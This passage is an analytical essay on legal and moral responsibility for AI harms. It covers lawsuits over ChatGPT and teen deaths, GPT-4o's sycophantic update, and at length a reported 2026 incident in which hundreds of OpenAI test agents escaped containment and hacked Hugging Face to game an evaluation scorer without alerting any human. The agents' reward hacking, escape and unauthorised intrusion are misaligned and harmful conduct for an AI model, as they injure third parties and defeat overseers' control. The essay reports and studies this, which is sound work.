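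OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading" protections for young users and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It cited parental controls and reminders to take a break. These measures may protect people now, but OpenAI introduced many of them after the deaths in the earlier suits. They also show that such protections were possible, and a jury may ask why OpenAI didn't add them sooner.

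Two days after the states sued, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. His parents say that he had no history of mental illness, and that months of conversation with ChatGPT about philosophy persuaded him that life was suffering. They also allege that OpenAI could flag dangerous conversations but never warned them (LBCI, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026). He died more than two months after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer app, so his parents probably can't rely only on evidence about that model.

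Later in October, the parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI over medical advice from ChatGPT that they say led to her death. They argue that OpenAI made copyright a firm rule that users can't override but gave its guidance on medical advice a lower priority. "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed," they allege, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The difference between the two rules is evidence of what OpenAI could have done, and perhaps of its priorities. It doesn't show that OpenAI expected her death, and a strict rule against medical advice would also harm people who can't see a doctor. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said she had used a model it has since withdrawn.

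As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the merits of any of these suits or set a trial date. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) presents the state cases as still at the allegation stage.

### Which person is the designer?

At a company like OpenAI, "the designer" is many people, and each of those involved in the April update could offer a reasonable defence. The engineers who added the thumbs signal could say that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The analysts could say that they measured and accurately reported what users liked. The expert testers had voiced their unease and apparently couldn't stop the launch. Whoever approved it had good figures and no clear objection.

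The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the *problem of many hands* in a 1980 article on public officials. When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result, and everyone may escape blame. Thompson still thought each official should answer for their own contribution, including a failure to object or to fix a faulty procedure.

On that approach, the testers did most of what they could, though "slightly off" was a weak warning. The people who approved the launch contributed more, because they knew that the experts' judgement conflicted with the figures and had the power to order another test. Senior managers also decided, or accepted, that sycophancy would not be grounds for blocking a release. OpenAI's account calls all of these people "we" and names none of them. That may be kind to its staff, but it means outsiders cannot judge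 individual responsibility.

In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham describe how organisations can make this worse through *agency laundering*. They define it as obscuring one's responsibility by having a technology or process take some action, and letting it keep others from demanding an account of the bad results. The launderer typically credits the process with some virtue, such as neutrality or accuracy. One of their examples is Facebook's automated system for suggesting advertising audiences, which had offered advertisers categories of antisemitic users. Facebook had built the system and given it that job, so it could not disown the categories just because no employee had written them.

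After the April update, OpenAI wrote of user feedback that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". It would have been laundering its agency if it had instead defended the update by saying that users voted for it. Its later defence in the Raine case blames the user, not a process, so that isn't agency laundering either, though a court can still reject it.

OpenAI faced the same temptation again in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with a newer model and many users protested. It restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Some users may have had good reasons to prefer the old model. But OpenAI had already publicly acknowledged that user approval can favour agreeable answers, so demand for an agreeable model was poor evidence that it was good for people.

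### What some employees knew and what the company knew

The law distinguishes *actual knowledge*, which a person has, from *constructive knowledge*, which it attributes to a person who should have found out. Courts normally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their jobs, if the information is relevant to those jobs.

Courts disagree about whether they may combine what different employees know to establish what a company knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. A federal appeals court approved a jury instruction that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew, even if no single employee knew enough to recognise the duty to report. In 2010, another appeals court refused to let the government prove a contractor's guilty knowledge this way under the False Claims Act,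 because it thought the method would punish companies for "loose constructive knowledge".

Before the April update, some staff knew that GPT-4o might be sycophantic, and some testers knew that the new version's tone had changed. Under the first approach, OpenAI would therefore have known both facts. But perhaps nobody had concluded from them that the new version was sycophantic, and combining what different people knew does not supply a conclusion that none of them reached.

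| What people at OpenAI had learned | Who had learned it | OpenAI's foresight |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o carried a risk of sycophancy | Staff who discussed it before April 2025 | Actual, but only of a general risk |
| The update felt slightly off | Expert testers, and those who launched it anyway | Actual as to the change in tone; at most constructive as to harm |
| The update validated doubts and urged impulsive actions | The company, which published this on 2 May 2025 | Actual, and of a kind of harm that could affect mental health |

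OpenAI's position therefore changed in May 2025, much as the maker of the hospital score lost its best excuse when it repeated the researchers' analysis. Someone suing over a later death can point out that OpenAI itself had described the danger. But OpenAI was describing a version it had withdrawn, so the plaintiff must also show that the restored model had the same fault to a serious degree.

The distinction matters less in an ordinary negligence claim, where it is enough that OpenAI should have known of the danger. It matters a great deal for punitive damages, which in California, as in K.G.M.'s case, require that someone senior consciously disregarded the danger. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), from the Florida Attorney General's Office, claims that the company suppressed internal safety warnings. This claim has some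 importance because the company must have received the warnings to suppress them. If Florida proves it, and proves that the warnings concerned the harm that followed, OpenAI's leaders could not say that they merely failed to find out.

If a program flagged hundreds of Adam Raine's messages and no employee read them, it is doubtful that anyone at OpenAI knew he was in danger. But there is a strong case that the company had constructive knowledge, because it had built the program to detect such danger and could have arranged for someone to read the flagged messages.

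Other suits followed a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI staff had discussed the suspect's account months earlier, that some had wanted to tell the police, and that the company's leaders had decided not to. OpenAI said the account had not met its standard for a report, which required a credible and imminent threat. Its lawyers now argue that the company doesn't have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about a patient's credible threats (Field (2026), in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). If the Journal's report is right, the leaders had actual knowledge of the warning, and the dispute is over how serious it was and what they had a duty to do about it.

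## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An *agent* is a model that carries out a task on a computer by itself, running commands and reacting to the results. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents off the internet and out of contact with one another. No person told them to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI connected it with its own test.

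According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the site's public models and datasets. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected with hacking tests. The agents also misused accounts belonging to customers of two other firms and got into part of OpenAI's own research network. The known victims were therefore mainly companies, and nobody reported a physical injury.

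OpenAI invited METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, to investigate with Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

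The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and read most of the transcripts using AI software that made mistakes. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and excluded its safeguards and its own response from the inquiry. Their findings are therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but not of what OpenAI's managers knew.

### A score the agents could already get

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known weakness. The agent is supposed to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI wanted to learn how well its models could hack so that it could choose suitable safeguards, and it used captured flags as the proxy. But many of the tasks seem to have no proper solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board came from those 198.

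Within hours, the agents had worked out the right flags without doing the tasks. They could have handed these in for full marks, because OpenAI's version of the scorer checked nothing else. However, they had read a public paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had found each flag. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 wrote about reaching the scorer or learning about it, and 89 about finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the search for solutions. ("Inferred" and similar words are shorthand here for the reasoning that the agents wrote out as they worked.)

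The attack was a form of cheating that brought "no improvement on evaluation score", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents were trying to satisfy a stricter scorer that OpenAI had never built. An engineer who had studied the real scorer beforehand would have found nothing in it that rewarded such an attack.

### A harm that nobody aimed at

The feed's designer wanted people watching at two in the morning, and Instagram's engineers wanted longer sessions. Both companies had a use for the behaviour that did the harm. OpenAI had no use for the break-in, which spoiled its measurement and led it to pause some of its most important training. Nobody at the company planned the attack, kept track of it or tried to protect it, so Bratman's marks of intention are missing. OpenAI doesn't meet Quinn's test either, because its plans didn't depend on anything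 that happened to Hugging Face. It had told the agents to use only the specified weakness. An intent-based account therefore gives no grounds for blaming any person for the break-in.

The agents' reasoning contains something closer to intent. Many of them wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task. One noted that its own task was impossible and that its peers were already taking part, and concluded, "We should continue." A few refused to join, but none alerted a human. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". If a person had written such notes, a prosecutor would have good evidence that he knew he was trespassing. But if machines can't deserve blame, as Porter and colleagues argue, the notes don't identify anyone who does.

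Defenders of an intent-based account could reply that OpenAI did intend the dangerous part. To measure the agents' full ability, it told them to attack software and switched off filters that normally block hacking. That is true, but attacking software inside a sealed test isn't wrong in itself. If running the test was wrong, it was because the agents might get out, so the criticism depends on what OpenAI could foresee.

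### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict what it will do. The maker or operator of an ordinary machine has that control. But a machine that learns can develop behaviour its maker could not have predicted even in principle, so blaming the maker would be unfair. The machine can't take the blame either, so nobody is responsible. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, and concluded that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close the gap.

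Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He thought it would be unfair to blame programmers for an attack the weapon chose on its own, especially if they had warned the army that this could happen.

Some replies divide the responsibility gap into parts. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, 2021) separates blame from the duties to explain what happened, answer to the public and prevent future harm. OpenAI could meet these three duties by investigating the break-in, publishing its findings and repairing its systems, whether or not anyone there deserved blame. This makes the gap smaller, but Hugging Face might still reasonably ask whether somebody was at fault.

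Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that a responsibility gap will open only if people allow it. A society can insist that companies answer for the systems they run, and a company that finds this too risky can choose not to run them. Her argument works best for compensation and duties of prevention. Blame is harder to assign by agreement, because it is unfair to condemn people for what they could not have avoided.

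The most persuasive reply is that responsibility can rest on an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he hits someone, but he could control whether he drank before driving. OpenAI likewise chose a hacking test, launched tens of thousands of agents, let some run for days, and left its usual safeguards off. These conditions seem to have mattered a great deal. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for customers. So although the company couldn't predict what any one agent would do, it could make this sort of behaviour much rarer.

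In *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), Manuel Vargas pointed out a weakness in such arguments. An earlier choice makes someone responsible for a later harm only if they could have foreseen the harm when they chose. Drivers know what alcohol does, but OpenAI could say that nobody knew hundreds of agents would organise themselves. Matthias was right that designers often can't predict such details, but they may still be able to predict the kind of harm. The feed's designer, for example, could predict lost sleep without knowing who would lose it.

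### The kind of harm and its exact course

Negligence law is much the same. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but the House of Lords held the workmen's employer liable because a child playing with a lamp might well get burned.

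The kind of harm still limits liability. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, where it caught fire and damaged a wharf. The Privy Council held that the defendants were not liable for the fire, because the trial judge had found that they could not reasonably have known the oil would burn on water.

Much therefore depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. OpenAI would prefer a narrow description, because nobody foresaw that hundreds of agents would divide the work of attacking a hosting company to learn about a check that did not exist. Hugging Face would prefer a broad one, in which agents told to hack escaped their test and hacked someone else.

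American courts often ask whether the harm came from one of the risks that made the conduct careless. OpenAI's technical report lists unauthorised network activity among the risks its controls were meant to address. The company had isolated its agents partly to stop them from reaching outside systems, so it would find it hard to argue that it couldn't foresee this kind of harm.

### Abungu's categories and Rane's presumptions

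Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, wants American courts to start from the broad description in some cases. In some states, judges consider foreseeability when deciding duty, breach and causation, so a judge who thinks an agent's behaviour was too strange to foresee can end the case at the duty stage.

Abungu would not change the law where it already favours claimants. At the duty stage, judges would ask whether the injury belongs to a broad category instead of examining the details of what the agent did. They would treat it as foreseeable, for example, that autonomous agents may injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. Courts would still examine the facts closely when deciding whether the developer had been careless and whether that carelessness was a close enough cause of the injury, so a careful developer could still win.

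Other scholars, including Gabriel Weil and Maarten Herbosch, had already argued that a foreseeable category of harm should be enough. Abungu adds a reason for giving claimants the benefit of the doubt. Developers make what Abungu calls "abstraction choices", preferring accuracy and efficiency to systems that people can understand and predict. It would be unfair to let them escape liability because of unpredictability they chose. Developers still choose to build an opaque model and give it hacking tasks, even though nobody yet knows how to build a transparent model with the same abilities and the only alternative is often to build none.

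The proposal covers only personal injury, so it applies to Hugging Face only by analogy. American courts are usually less willing to find a duty where the claimant has lost only money. If a court did extend the proposal, Hugging Face could probably show that OpenAI owed it a duty, and the dispute would then be about OpenAI's precautions. OpenAI could say that it had to switch off the filters to measure what its models could do. That is a good defence for switching off filters that block an agent's actions, but a much weaker one for not running monitors that only read an agent's reasoning and alert staff. OpenAI already used such monitors on other work.

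Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that ordinary people can't reliably predict harmful AI behaviour because it differs from human behaviour in unexpected ways. Developers could learn to predict more of it by testing, but they have little incentive to do so, since what they find may count against them.

Rane therefore proposes legal presumptions that a developer can rebut. Courts would presume that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour, and that AI should stay out of decisions that carry a significant possibility of harm to people. The grounds for rebuttal include publishing a full analysis of the model's behaviour, showing independent tests on realistic uses, releasing data and code that others can check, and reviewing any new use of an approved model. To decide whether harm was reasonably foreseeable, courts would ask two main questions:

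1. Could unpredictable behaviour in this use lead to serious harm?
2. Can a human override an unreasonable action or decision by the model?

The answer to the first question is clearly yes for a hacking test. The second is less straightforward. OpenAI's staff had the power to stop the agents and used it once they understood what was happening. But for more than a week nobody realised they needed to, so that power was of little use during that time.

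OpenAI would have struggled to rebut the presumptions, since it had neither published an analysis of its internal model nor had outsiders test it. Rane's grounds for rebuttal fit a finished product, such as a self-driving car, better than a laboratory experiment, because a developer can't fully describe a model's behaviour before running the tests that reveal it. For an experiment like this one, a court might do better to ask whether an outsider had checked the test environment.

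### Earlier warnings

By July 2026, developers had plenty of public evidence that AI models exploit flaws in their scoring. This behaviour is known as *reward hacking*.

- In 2016, OpenAI described a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by hitting the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race.
- In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a model in training had cheated on programming tests, often after writing out its plan to do so.
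- That year, researchers also published the tests in which models cheated at chess.
- In May 2026, METR published its Frontier Risk Report, which documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.
- METR also noted in late July that Anthropic had reported agents escaping their test environments to cheat on tasks.

A developer could learn from the boat and the programming tests only that models cheat. A developer who knew before July about the agents that escaped to cheat could also learn that a test's boundaries might not hold. None of these examples involved hundreds of agents attacking another company. But a developer who knew that models cheat, and who was about to give thousands of them hacking tasks, had good reason to watch them closely.

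OpenAI also had private warnings, which OpenAI's technical report sets out:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of internet access that OpenAI had forbidden | The leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp the importance of the message board |
| 27 June | Responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
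| 5 July | Responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of an internal service | They took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew about; OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July |

OpenAI as a company therefore had actual knowledge of several small breaches. It is less clear whether any one person saw the whole pattern, which is again the problem of many hands. The people who restarted the tests had at least repaired what they knew to be broken. They would have been reckless if they had suspected that the agents would get out again and continued anyway, but OpenAI's account doesn't show this. The account does suggest that the company was negligent in how it passed warnings to the people who could act on them.

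OpenAI's technical report also contains the best argument for excusing the company. In it, OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation, and attributes it to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The agents found previously unknown flaws and cooperated on a scale that nobody had seen before. People who know how an event turned out also tend to overestimate how predictable it was. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it improved that monitoring using lessons from the incident.

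The argument against the excuse is that each element of the break-in had already appeared on a smaller scale. Agents had cheated in training and were sometimes rewarded for it, which made them more likely to cheat again. They had also kept working on impossible tasks, gained access to the internet and left one another messages. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes a similar pattern at NASA, where nobody wanted a disaster either. Engineers had seen damage to the space shuttle's rubber seals on earlier flights and gradually came to accept it because each flight had returned safely.

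The warnings seem to outweigh the excuse. The size of the attack was unprecedented, but negligence law doesn't generally require a defendant to foresee how extensive a harm will be. OpenAI also didn't need to imagine 700 agents working together to see that it should monitor a test whose agents had escaped a few weeks before. The novelty of the attack is a better defence against a charge of recklessness, because people can't consciously disregard a danger that hasn't occurred to them.

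### What OpenAI accepted and changed

In its public statement, OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report, published the same day, says only that they "could have" done so. The report's wording concedes that OpenAI had an opportunity to respond earlier but not, as the statement's does, that it fell short of a standard. The statement also describes the agents' behaviour as dangerous actions that "no human directed", which is accurate but answers only the charge that someone intended those actions.

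OpenAI locked away the research model and stopped all work with it. It now requires monitoring of the agents' reasoning whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with access to tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, which directly address the failures of May and June.

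OpenAI is also changing the proxy itself by adding scoring that rewards a model for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This should reduce the incentive for agents to keep trying regardless of the consequences. However, an agent could learn to exploit the new scoring by declaring difficult tasks broken.

A complaint later filed by California, as reported by IBTimes UK, alleges that on 20 September an agent in a training run again escaped its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. It says OpenAI detected this within minutes but the run continued for another two hours. This escape seems to have caused much less harm than the one in July. But OpenAI had by then published its own account of the danger, so it could no longer call such an escape unexpected.

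### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and sued it on 16 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance (a harm to the community at large). It wants the court to order safer testing, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation.

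Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's choice to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). This is a legal version of the tracing argument, since Bonta bases the company's responsibility on the conditions that people there chose, without claiming that any of them wanted the break-in.

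The complaint says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of these incidents public. The incidents were not necessarily successful attacks. Their dates matter for foreseeability, because incidents before July would have given OpenAI notice of the risk, while later ones would help show whether its changes worked.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it is a risky defence to the charge of foreseeability because it implies that OpenAI has also identified the challenge. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on the state's claims.

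## Laws that ask for intent and laws that ask for effect

California's suit against OpenAI relies on laws much older than AI agents. Since 2024, legislatures have also passed laws specifically about AI, and each has had to decide how much the developer's state of mind should matter. Texas required intent, while Colorado required reasonable care but dropped that standard before the law took effect. The European Union's ban on manipulation can apply to a company that never meant to manipulate anyone.

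### The Texas intent rule

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act came into force on 1 January 2026. Section 552.056 of the Texas *Business and Commerce Code* forbids developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected class. A disparate impact is "not sufficient by itself" to demonstrate that intent. Section 552.052 forbids developing or deploying a system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm, violence or crime.

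The Texas Legislature had first considered a much stricter bill, *H.B. No. 1709*, which would have required companies to use "reasonable care" against "known or reasonably foreseeable risks" of discrimination by high-risk systems. In March 2025, Representative Giovanni Capriglione, who wrote the bill, proposed a new one based on intent. *Texas Two-Step*, a commentary by the law firm Fisher Phillips, calls this a "soft-touch" approach. The firm's *The Next State to Regulate AI Will Be Texas* points out that intentional discrimination was already illegal in Texas, so the new ban mainly confirms that people can't get round the old one by using AI. But it also adds penalties of up to $200,000 for a violation that the company can't put right.

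The intent rule doesn't fit very well with the reasons for passing the act. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) reports that witnesses raised concerns about systems that may "inadvertently" perpetuate bias, and it lists protection from "reasonably foreseeable risks" among the act's purposes. A ban on intentional discrimination doesn't cover inadvertent bias, even when that bias is foreseeable.

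The state can still prove intent without a confession. The words "by itself" mean that a disparate impact can count as evidence alongside other evidence. In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corporation* (1977), a zoning case, the US Supreme Court listed circumstances from which a court may infer a discriminatory purpose, including the events leading up to the decision, departures from normal procedure, and what the decision-makers said at the time. A Texas court could consider the same circumstances.

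Suppose a company's tenant-screening software rejects Black applicants twice as often as White applicants with the same income and rent history. That gap alone wouldn't prove intent. The evidence of intent would be stronger if the engineers had built a version that predicted missed rent equally well without the gap, and a manager went back to the old version without giving a reason. It would be stronger still if she skipped the review that every other change goes through. But if she went back because the new version crashed twice a day, she accepted the gap without wanting it, which is not intent under the *Feeney* test.

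To find such evidence, the attorney general can respond to a complaint by demanding the metrics a company uses to evaluate its system and any "known limitations". The company then has 60 days to cure a violation before the state can sue. It also has a defence if it discovered the violation through testing or feedback from others. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, as introduced, gave this defence to a company that "discovers and cures" a violation, but the final text has only "discovers". It is hard to see how a company could learn from a test that it had meant to discriminate. The defence might help where one employee rigged a system and colleagues caught it.

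### What Colorado repealed

Colorado's 2024 act required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". High-risk systems were those that played a substantial part in decisions about things like jobs, loans and housing. The term "algorithmic discrimination" covered unlawful differences in impact as well as treatment, so a company could break the law through carelessness alone.

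In his signing statement, Governor Jared Polis objected that laws against discrimination generally target intentional conduct, whereas this act regulated results "regardless of intent". He asked legislators to reconsider. His description of other laws was only partly right, because federal employment law has covered unintended effects since *Griggs* in 1971.

Businesses objected to the act's standard and, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), to its broad risk-management duties and required impact assessments. Consumer Reports, which had supported the act, argued that people often don't know when an algorithm has helped to decide whether they get a job or a loan. Applicants who don't know this can't look for bias themselves, which is a reason to make the company do it.

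The act never took effect. It was due to start on 30 June 2026, but on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The state's attorney general also said he would not enforce it that summer (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). On 14 May, Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189. It will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI developer xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

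The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments. Developers must instead tell the businesses that use their systems about known risks and limitations. Those businesses must tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to explain the software's role. It must also let the person correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, ask a human to reconsider.

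Discriminatory software can still lead to liability under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws. Courts will divide fault between the developer and the business that used the system, and neither can cite the use of the technology as an excuse. Whether a claimant must prove intent therefore depends on which of those laws she sues under.

The biggest change for a designer who optimises a proxy may be that the new act drops the words "reasonably foreseeable". The 2024 act covered risks that a careful developer would have found, but the new disclosure duty covers only *known* risks, so a developer who never tests for bias has less to disclose. Most of the new act also does not apply to health providers covered by federal privacy law or to companies that provide services to them, so the maker of the hospital risk score would probably not have had to make the disclosures.

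### "The objective, or the effect"

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the original proposal covered only systems intended to distort behaviour, and later drafting added those that merely have this effect.

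The words "purposefully" and "effect" are compatible in Article 5 because "purposefully" describes the technique, while "the objective, or the effect" describes the distortion. For example, the designer of a fitness app might write messages that shame users who skip a day, hoping to get them back to a sensible routine. If some users feel so ashamed that they train on injured knees, Article 5 can still apply because she used shame on purpose, even though she did not aim to overwhelm anyone's judgement.

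The word "purposefully" is harder to apply when no human chose the technique. For example, a chatbot trained to keep conversations going might learn to sound hurt whenever a user says goodbye. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 cover such cases by extending the ban to systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". One of their examples is a system that learns to manipulate people because manipulation earns high scores during training on human feedback, much as GPT-4o learned to flatter. On this reading, which is close to Zack Davis's idea of algorithmic intent, a technique is purposeful if it is objectively aimed at controlling people in a way that undermines their free choice.

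The guidelines also exempt merely incidental manipulation from the ban if the provider has taken appropriate measures against harms that are reasonably likely. Nor do they hold the provider responsible for harm from outside causes that it could not reasonably have foreseen or controlled. So although Article 5 refers to effects, the Commission would apply it rather like a negligence rule.

The Commission may be wrong. LexisNexis' *Commission issues Guidelines on prohibited AI practices under AI Act* explains that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. A company could argue that "purposefully" must require a person with a purpose. It could also point out that the guidelines recommend reading the bans narrowly, because breaching one can bring a fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the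 act's preamble, a provider need not intend significant harm, but this doesn't settle whether somebody must intend the technique.

### California's AB 316 and the new Product Liability Directive

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by saying that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The statute does not create a new right to sue, and a claimant in negligence must still prove carelessness. Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was partly at fault.

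If Hugging Face sued OpenAI in California, AB 316 would bar OpenAI from arguing in its defence that its agents had acted on their own. OpenAI could still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agents did, so the law allows Matthias's argument that a maker can't always predict what a learning machine will do.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, goes further by imposing strict liability for defective products. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product, including AI systems and cloud software. OpenAI's argument in the American cases that ChatGPT is a service would therefore be of little use against a claim under the directive. Free and open-source software is exempt if it is supplied outside a commercial activity.

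A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Damage includes medically recognised harm to mental health.

The directive also makes these things easier to prove. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult, a claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely for the court to presume it, though the company may try to prove otherwise. The company can also escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defence.

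### A companion app and a memo

Suppose a company builds a companion app, a chatbot that acts as a friend, and trains it to make conversations last longer. Before launch, an analyst writes a memo predicting that 2% of users will become dependent, meaning that they will try to cut down, fail, and neglect their sleep, work or friends. The head of product reads the memo and launches the app unchanged in January 2027. It attracts 500,000 users, so the prediction implies 10,000 dependent people.

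One of them is Anna, who is 26. Whenever she says goodnight, the app replies that it will be lonely without her, a response it learned in training. She stays to keep talking, sleeps badly for months and loses her job, and her doctor diagnoses depression. The legal outcome depends on where she lives.

| Law | Does it apply? | What must someone prove? | Does the memo matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas AI act | No, because its ban on manipulation doesn't cover dependence | An aim to encourage self-harm, violence or crime | Not to this claim, though the attorney general might obtain it |
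| Colorado SB 26-189 | No, because the app makes no decisions about jobs, loans or similar matters | A failure to give the required information or let people challenge a decision | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Probably, if the app's pleading counts as manipulative | The technique, the distorted behaviour, and significant harm or its likelihood | Yes, because it shows that the company foresaw harm and took no precautions |
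| California negligence law with AB 316 | Yes | Carelessness that caused Anna's depression | Yes, on carelessness and on punitive damages |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Yes | A defect that caused her depression | Yes, as evidence of a defect and against one defence |

In Texas, the company would not be liable under section 552.052 even if the memo had said that it *wanted* users to become dependent. H.B. 149 originally had a clause on manipulation that bypasses informed decision-making, which was closer to Anna's case. But that clause covered only the intentional use of deceptive trade practices, and it is not in the final law. If the memo had predicted suicides, the harm would be of a kind that section 552.052 covers, but the company would still not have aimed at it. The word "aims" seems to exclude what Bentham called oblique intention. Only the state can enforce the act, so Anna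 would need to rely on ordinary negligence law.

If the same company sold a hiring tool and the memo predicted that it would underrate applicants over 50, this would be a known limitation under Colorado's new law, and the company would have to tell the employers who used the tool. If it knowingly failed to, it could lose the 60 days that the law normally allows to correct a violation. If nobody had investigated, the company might have had no known limitation to disclose.

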